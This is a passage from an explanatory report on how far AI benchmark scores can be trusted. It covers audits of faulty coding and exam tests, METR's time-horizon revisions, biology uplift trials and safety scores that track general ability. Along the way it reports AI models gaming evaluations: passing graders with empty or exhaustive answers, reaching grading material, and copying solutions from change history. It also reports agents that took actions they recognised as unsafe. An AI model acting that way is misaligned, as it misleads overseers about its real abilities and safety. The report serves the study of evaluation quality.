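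The number of experts needed for a baseline depends on how much their scores vary. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a baseline of five experts has a standard error of nearly 7 points. To have a good chance of detecting that a model is 10 points better than the average expert, evaluators would need about 18 experts, even if they knew the model's score exactly.

### Items written by models

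Language models can write test items much faster than experts. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used models to generate 154 sets of questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, many of them about tendencies such as flattering the user or seeking resources. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its models could generate an evaluation in minutes, compared with days or months for people. Its 2025 tools Petri and Bloom also use models to carry out whole test conversations and grade them.

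Generating items quickly with a model is especially useful for propensity tests, which are usually hard to build because they must cover many situations. The label records which answer would show the tendency, and a layperson can often check it. An expert-level capability test, however, needs someone who knows the answer. A model can write a plausible question about a failed experiment and give the wrong answer in the key, and a crowdworker would not notice. Anthropic still relied on people to verify generated items, and warned that such items may contain the model's biases and fabrications.

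Mistakes in a model-written key can also raise scores, whereas an expert's mistakes tend to lower them. Suppose that 10 of 100 keys are wrong and that the tested model answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly. If the errors in the key are unrelated to the model's own, the model loses credit for about 8 correct answers and scores about 72. But if a similar model wrote the key and makes the same errors, the 10 wrong keys may match 10 of the tested model's wrong answers, giving it a score of 90. An evaluator could mistake the close agreement between the two models for evidence that the key is sound.

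When Anthropic used models instead of people to search for harmful behaviour during training, people judged the resulting models to be more harmless. This supports replacing people in that search, but it doesn't show that models could write a sound virology test, because the result concerns training and failures that anyone can recognise once they see them.

Having experts and AI systems write questions together seems sensible for such subjects, as physicians and AI systems did for the private questions in *LiveClin*. In a fair test, experts alone, AI systems alone, and experts working with AI systems would each write questions for the same threat model. Other specialists would then check the answer keys without knowing who had written which question, and evaluators would compare how well each set distinguished between models of known ability.

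### Scarce experts and their interests

Expert work takes a lot of time, even for simple formats. BBQ took eight people six months, or about two person-years of work, and one of Anthropic's best engineers needed an uninterrupted week to implement and test it. In *TasteVal*, preparation alone took between 96 and 384 paid hours. Each new task also needs its own rubric. Pencharz and colleagues report that their model grades correlated strongly with expert grades after several rounds of revision, but that little of this effort carried over to other tasks.

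Because experts are scarce, a few of them can also have a large influence on an evaluation. A small group of experts set AISI's cut-off for a feasible plan and decided how each rubric level relates to the chance of success. Pencharz and colleagues would prefer the consensus of a larger group. If three specialists believe a certain step is essential and a model finds a way around it, the model will score too low on the rubric, and adding more plans to the test won't correct the mistake.

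The experts who know most about a model usually work for its developer, which has an interest in the result. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to disclose the affiliations of the people who wrote a grading key, and the developer's role if it helped an outside organisation build the test. Complete separation from the developer also has drawbacks. In an early audit of Anthropic's models, the Alignment Research Center kept details of its methods from the company to protect the integrity of the test. After reading the final report, Anthropic thought it could have helped the auditors find more of the concerning behaviour they sought, because its staff knew how to get the most out of the models. As a compromise, outside evaluators could choose the tasks and keep the answer key, while the developer's engineers help elicit the model's abilities on separate practice tasks.

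## Audits and repairs: what repeated checking finds and what revision can spoil

Expert authors and reviewers still leave errors in tests, and many are found only after models have taken them. Several organisations have rechecked well-known tests item by item. The error rates they report vary from about 15% to about 60%, partly because they chose the items to check in very different ways.

### Two audits of coding tests

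SWE-bench Verified is the audited test most directly linked to safety decisions. OpenAI built it in 2024 and used the scores to track risks under its safety policy. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company therefore had to examine the tests themselves, because flawed tests could lead it to underestimate or overestimate a model in an important risk category.

In each problem, the model receives a report of a fault in a real program and has to change the code to fix it. The repair counts if the changed code passes hidden tests, which are small programs that run it. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

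In February 2026 OpenAI returned to the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

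In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the hidden tests required specific details of one particular repair. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a sound repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics program, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

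Three experts had approved each of these problems in 2024. Reviewers can miss a mismatch between the description and the tests because each can look reasonable to someone reading it. The mismatch becomes obvious when a good solution fails the tests.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faults should be most common. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362. Some of those may have the opposite fault, tests so lax that a wrong repair passes. Auditors would not find this fault by checking only the problems that a model often failed.

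If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the best score at the time, 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. This suggests a leak, as do the hidden grading rules that Kimi K3.1 stated.

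OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents that could run the code reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, formed their own judgement before seeing the automatic analysis, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both figures are too low if the filter missed any faulty tasks.

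A model can still pass a broken task. The best pass rate on the test was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Lax tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so on at least 36 others the model apparently passed tests that were too strict or that conflicted with the instructions. It may have guessed well, remembered the original code or looked up the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change history.

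OpenAI has an interest in these findings, because a fault in the test excuses its models' failures. But the findings also embarrassed OpenAI, which had built one of the tests and recommended the other. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong page, provides a rough outside check on the SWE-bench Pro findings. It reports, from an audit of the whole set, that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Without the tasks whose main fault was lax tests, OpenAI's two counts are about 23% and 25%, near the top of that range.

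Errors on this scale could reverse a safety decision. Suppose that nobody can pass 30% of the tasks in a test of the insider attack described at the beginning, where the danger threshold was a success rate of 10%. A model that truly succeeds 10% of the time would score

0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07

and appear to be below the threshold. Its true success rate would have to reach about 14% before the test showed 10%. An evaluator who knew the share of impossible tasks could divide the score by 0.70, but it is safer to find those tasks and remove them, because the share is only an estimate.

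### Questions that survive because models fail them

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from questions that leading models got wrong. Contributors tested each question on several models before submitting it. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. They awarded $500,000 in prizes for the best 550 questions, including $5,000 for each of the top 50.

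This filter makes a test harder, but a question with a wrong answer key also defeats the models. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and that models fail 10% of the 950 sound ones. The filter then keeps 95 sound questions. It also keeps all 50 with wrong keys, assuming that no model happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. The share of wrong keys has risen from 5% to

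50 / (50 + 95) ≈ 34%

The problem becomes worse as models improve. If they fail only 2% of the sound questions, the filter keeps 19 sound questions along with the same 50 flawed ones, so 72% of the test is flawed. A builder who filters questions with the strongest available models therefore needs the most careful human checking afterwards.

Humanity's Last Exam did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, because many questions were so specialised. It asked them mainly to check whether each question followed the guidelines. After release, it offered rewards to people who reported errors.

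FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, tested its agents on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 and noticed mistakes in the questions. It then had human reviewers and AI check the answer key against published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. The company had an interest in the result because wrong answers in the key could lower its agents' scores.

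The organisers replied with their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. When the organisers counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They argue that a single reviewer often misses something, such as a decades-old paper that confirms the answer. They add that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, whereas outside reviewers looked for proof that the answer was right.

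Counting every objection will include some mistakes by reviewers. But the organisers' procedure may miss some real errors, since it let the authors defend their questions. Even the lower figure is large for a test that many people cite as a measure of expert knowledge.

For the exam as a whole, the organisers had students from leading American universities fully solve 200 questions. They then removed or revised questions that resembled the faulty ones and repeated the check on 200 others. The second check gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4%, though with a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 20%.

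### Repairs that raise scores but keep the ranking

A larger team has since tried to repair the whole exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes and revised 1,143. They could not settle whether the other 689 were valid, often because the answer depended on unstated assumptions or on expertise they lacked. Independent teams of experts proposed repairs, and other experts chose between the proposals. Many of the revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score.

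The researchers then tested models on the original and revised versions, using only questions without images. "Repaired questions" in the table are those where the question or the answer had changed:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
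| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most of the models, the gain on all questions is about a quarter of the gain on the repaired ones. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the exam's questions had errors that could affect a score. That share is much closer to FutureHouse's estimate for biology and chemistry than to the organisers' 15.4%.

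The repaired questions separate the models poorly. Grok 4.1 is 19 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the revised exam as a whole, but only 6 points behind on the repaired questions. The filter may be responsible, because easy questions could pass it if their answer keys were wrong, and correcting the keys left those easy questions in the exam.

Models may also have influenced the corrections. Zhai and colleagues compared the original answer keys with answers from several leading models and let models suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. If the new keys favour the answers the models agreed on, all the models will score well on them. To test this, specialists who had not seen any model's answers could solve a sample of the repaired questions.

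Some corrections also depend on how one reads the question. One item concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often a model would accept drafts from an identical copy of itself. The original answer was slightly less than always, because hardware introduces small numerical differences. The revisers changed it to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

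The team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so its revisions to the test could favour those models. Qwen3-Max's gain of 8.2 points doesn't suggest that they do, since the other six models gained between 7.8 and 11.5.

Epoch AI found errors in a still larger share of its own test, FrontierMath, even though experts wrote the problems and the grading was automatic. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Errors were about as common in the hardest tier (38%) as in the other three (43%).

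Epoch AI had a reputation to protect, which makes such a high figure more believable. It also had funding from OpenAI, whose models stood to gain from corrections. There is no sign that the corrections favoured them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, initially led the corrected leaderboard. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

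The models in the table also stayed in the same order, except that the revision broke a tie. But errors in an exam can move a model across a threshold even when they don't change the ranking. If the threshold were 40%, GPT-5.2 would be clearly below it on the original exam and above it on the revised one.

### Agent tests that pass too much

Errors in question sets mostly lower scores, while many errors in tests of agents raise them. Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined agent tests in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, and a comment under the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes their main results.

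τ-bench, which tests agents that serve customers, counted empty responses as successes. Its reliance on trivial outcomes and short pieces of text overestimated performance by 38%, and agents could also pass by listing every possible answer. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, agents could reach the material used for grading and score 100% without solving any task. KernelBench tests code for graphics chips, and because it tried the code on too few unusual inputs, it overestimated correctness by about 31%.

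OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer, had a fault that instead made scores too low. Some of its tasks involve live websites. Nobody had altered the test, but the websites changed and the grader still checked for the old page elements, so the test underestimated performance on browser tasks by 28%. Test builders can avoid this problem by storing copies of the websites.

The researchers turned their findings into a checklist for test builders. Applying it to the cybersecurity test CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. They had some interest in showing that their own checklist worked, but anyone can confirm that a grader accepts an empty response.

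A test may contain both lax graders and faulty keys, and the final score doesn't reveal which has the larger effect.

### A cycle of revision

Most of these faults would have appeared in the small trial run that Anthropic recommends. Reading the transcripts of successes as well as failures is important, because a lax grader's mistakes appear only among the successes.

Next, skilled people attempt the tasks with the same instructions the model received. If they all fail a task, it may be impossible or badly described. Their attempts also give the builder correct solutions that differ from the official one. The grader should accept those and reject an empty response. Running a second correct solution would have exposed the tests that required "get_annotation", and submitting an empty response would have exposed the fault in τ-bench.

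The builder then repairs the items and the grader, and repeats the trial until new runs stop revealing serious faults. The builder then freezes everything that affects the score, including the harness and the statistical method, and gives the result a version number. Nobody should test the model that the safety decision is about until this is done. The builder corrects any later errors in a new version, publishes a list of the changes, and retests older models so that readers can compare them with newer ones.

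AI agents make these checks cheaper. On SWE-bench Pro, they found most of the faults that the engineers did, but they reported lax tests as the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. Lax tests make a model look more capable than it is, and a builder who relied on agents alone could leave some of them in.

### METR's two revisions

METR revised its task suite in January 2026. The original suite, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had 170 tasks. The new version, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, and others were easy to pass by exploiting the grader. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

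The new long tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest.

METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. These are some of the 50% time horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
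|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above three hours. GPT-5 would have been below that limit in the old version and above it in the new one, although the model had not changed. The developer would have had to decide which version the promise referred to.

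METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the intervals account for the variation expected from a completely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their tasks, so their results should be closer together than the intervals imply.

The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* presents faster progress as the most relevant news in the update. Some of this acceleration doesn't depend on the revision, because the old version already gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, compared with a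 long-term average of 196. The new version lowered the estimate for the period since 2024 to 89 days.

METR had also replaced its in-house evaluation software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which AISI developed. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same time horizons with either system. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the changes in its estimates.

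A second revision followed in March, this time to the calculation. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The software that fitted this curve contained a penalty for large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat.

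This matters most for strong models. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, and there are few longer tasks to test it on. If β is 1, its time horizon is 9 hours. If β is 0.8, the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% only at about 16 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% when METR removed the penalty on 3 March. The January figures in the table predate this correction.

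The report also tests other reasonable changes to the method, and several affect the results more than the mistake did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon was about 12 hours with all tasks and 7 hours and 11 minutes with only the private ones. METR thinks this gap is more likely to come from the model being particularly good at a few public tasks about optimising software than from a leak. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

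In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not done in reality. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and removing them made it steeper. Because the time horizon can fall when a model does better, it is a poor basis for a strict limit, at least for a model this close to the upper limit of the task suite.

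Errors in the task lengths add further uncertainty, which METR's confidence intervals do not include. METR found that 80% of its estimates of how long tasks take people were within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too long, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

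### When revision makes a test worse

Builders choose how to make each repair, and choosing after they have seen the scores can bias a test. METR published its alternatives, but an evaluator who wanted a low figure for Opus 4.6 could have reported only the result for private tasks and given a respectable reason.

A common mistake is to repair only the tasks that gave surprising results. For example, a model might have a true success rate of 60% on a test of 100 tasks, but the grader rejects every answer on 10 tasks and accepts every answer on another 10. The expected score is then 58, with 48 from the 80 sound tasks and 10 from the lax ones. If the developer thinks this score is too low and looks for faults only among the failures, repairing the 10 strict graders adds 6 successes. The score rises to 64, which is further from 60 even though the test has fewer faults.

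Anthropic's repairs to CORE-Bench, described earlier, removed real faults in the grader. But a developer is more likely to look for such faults when its model does unexpectedly badly. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer is tempted to look for them when its model does well, because a high score may delay a release. Examining only the successes, for example to disqualify cheating, can lower the score but not raise it.

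Evaluators can avoid this bias by checking random samples of both successes and failures, and by hiding from the reviewers which model produced each attempt. They should also decide in advance what justifies removing an item. If they find a fault later, they can report the score with and without the affected items.

Builders can also fit a test too closely to the models they have. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case. Suppose each of six models has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. All six will fail it about 12% of the time, and the question may then enter the test as one that no model can answer. When the same models try again, each still has a 30% chance, so their scores tend to rise from zero even though the models have not improved. The exam's organisers caution that small gains near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

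The filter also selects for those models' particular weaknesses. A later model with different weaknesses may do much better without being more capable overall. The improvement would be especially misleading in a safety test, where the tasks should come from the threat model.

The usual protection is for the builder to make decisions on one group of tasks, called the development tasks, and measure the result on another. When METR adapts its harness to a new model, for example, it adjusts the prompts and tools on development tasks and then scores the model on separate test tasks. An adjustment that only helps with quirks of the development tasks won't raise the reported score.

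METR compared ways of fitting its time-horizon curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting a model's results on it. A curve with the same slope for every model predicted these results best. This test gives an evaluator a reason to choose a method regardless of whether the resulting time horizon is convenient.

Dividing the tasks cannot prevent errors in the test tasks, and correcting them makes old and new scores harder to compare. METR therefore keeps both versions of its results on its site under separate labels and publishes the code and data. Epoch AI also keeps its original FrontierMath results and has retested some notable models on the corrected problems.

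Retesting is not always possible. METR left out some older models because they were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-3, because testing them would have required major changes to the harness. Builders can reduce this problem by saving every model's complete output, which they can score again if a later version changes only the grader. If the instructions change or tasks are added, they have to run the models again, so it is worth doing this before the old models become unavailable.

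## Trials with people: whether high scores go with real-world effects

A test can be hard, uncontaminated, written by experts and carefully revised, and still be a poor predictor of the harm it is meant to assess. A high score on virology questions suggests that a model could help someone produce a virus, but the score measures only the model's own answers. A person using the model would also have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the physical work.

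An uplift trial measures this help directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give both groups the same task, and compare how well they do. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so researchers can attribute the difference in results to the model if it is too large to be explained by chance. The group without the model usually keeps its internet access, because a real attacker would have it.

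### Novices in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this kind at the time. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial doesn't cause disease.

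One group of 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Each task stated a goal but no method, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

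The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three, as did five people without them. The table gives the results for each task, and some of the success rates are calculated from the published ratios and differences.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
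|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the model group did significantly better at cell culture (80% compared with 63%). But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

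After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, and a tripling is unlikely. The group with AI access also got further before failing, with a larger share reaching each of 21 of the 22 monitored steps. These aren't 21 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who gets ahead early is counted again at later steps.

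### Written tasks with models of the same period

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, then tested whether novices could use that ability in computer-based biology tasks. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest, either with several leading models or with the internet alone.

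| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Over all eight sets, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The reported figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio. The study was less strictly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants did all the short-answer tests, alternating between working with and without models, and the other 47 did the coding and design tasks.

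*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work. But a ratio of success rates depends on the control group's rate. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so no model could have doubled that rate. The odds ratio for cell culture was about 1.8, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.5. The interval for the written tasks is 2.6 to 6.9. Because the intervals overlap, the studies suggest a gap between written and practical work but don't establish how large it is.

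### Why the help may not have reached the bench

The usual explanation is tacit skill, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see how the work is done.

However, the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, but it was much easier than they thought. Models brought no visible benefit in molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents. Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for this task. People with models requested materials sooner but were no quicker to request the correct ones. In Zhang and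 colleagues' written tests, molecular biology was also the subject in which novices with models still did worse than experts. Scores by subject may therefore have predicted the laboratory results better than the headline comparison with virologists did.

Novices may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Those who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture, but they may have asked for more help because they were struggling. The written study provides better evidence, because models working alone scored 49.2% on its molecular biology test, about twice as much as novices who had models to consult. A model's own score can thus overstate how well an untrained user will do with its help.

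The trial also had low statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. With the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have needed about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

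Finally, the models have improved. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end of the trial. How much newer models would help depends on which explanation is right. If wrong DNA sequences were the main obstacle, a more accurate model could remove it quickly. If the obstacle was manual skill, better written answers would help less, and video guidance or laboratory automation might matter more.

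### Trials run by developers

AI companies also run uplift trials, which are usually much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists several. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as acquiring a bioweapon and say the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with eight people and found no evidence of uplift.

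The same list includes a laboratory pilot with five people in each group, in which the group with AI did better. Samples this small can detect only very large effects. For example, if four of five people succeeded with a model and one of five without it, a gap at least that large in the model's favour would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a newer trial, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. The comparison group had Kimi K3, a rival model, rather than only the internet. The company scored the plans against 14 things that a workable protocol should contain, but nobody tried them in a laboratory. This design is suited to testing whether releasing the model would add to the existing danger, but it cannot show that the model is harmless, because two equally dangerous models would also produce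 no difference. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

### Code that passes its tests

It is easier to compare a score with the real-world outcome it stands for in programming, because the people who decide that outcome are available. SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to score each software repair, but in practice a project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

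For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 repairs by five AI models and 47 repairs by people that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers weren't told who had written each repair. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test score, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

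METR assumed that the maintainers would also have rejected every repair that failed the hidden tests. OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject good repairs, so this assumption may be wrong. METR checked repairs for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a good repair, but with so small a sample, the true rate could still be above 10%.

Maintainers rejected some fixes over style or project standards, and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. An attacker wouldn't care about style, so for a cyberattack the automated score could be more accurate than the maintainers' verdict. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code.

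An earlier METR study compared experienced programmers working with and without AI and found that AI slowed them down. The best models at the time could resolve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

It is harder to run a trial for a propensity such as dishonesty, because researchers cannot wait for a model to cause serious harm. They can at least check whether a safety score tells them anything that a general ability score does not. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this in three steps:

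1. They collected models' scores on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and put each benchmark on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and served as each model's general ability score.
3. They ranked the models by general ability and by each safety test, with higher safety scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

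| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Shows little social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
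| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

The ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were about as closely tied to general ability as those benchmarks were. Around half of the safety tests showed this pattern. A developer could raise its score on such tests by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to.

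A test of dangerous knowledge can be sound even if its scores correlate strongly with general ability, since a more capable model probably does know more about weapons. But if an evaluator can largely predict the result from a general score, the test is most useful for exceptions, such as a model with extra training in biology or one whose developer has tried to remove hazardous knowledge. A weak correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, because random numbers wouldn't correlate with ability at all.

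This study included only 26 models, which are now old. With so few, a correlation of 0.40, which Ren and colleagues use as the upper limit for "low", would have a confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.7. Such results can be unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, found that among 7 models, those that did better on one safety test tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

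Newer tests give some support to the distinction between ETHICS, which tests whether a model can judge what is right, and MACHIAVELLI, which records what a model does. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several tests in which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. In some, the more capable models misbehaved more or were easier to attack. A good score on a written test of the rules is therefore poor evidence that a model will follow them.

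### What a written test can still support

Uplift trials cannot replace written tests. The 153 laboratory participants spent more than 22,000 hours on the tasks, and the results appeared six months after the last session, when newer models were already in use. Even this trial only approximated real-world work, because it provided a fully equipped laboratory, left out the acquisition of materials, and split the work into separate tasks. It also gave participants several models at once, so it cannot show whether models with higher scores on written tests help more. Researchers could test this by giving different groups different models, including an older one so that results could be compared across trials, but they would need many participants.

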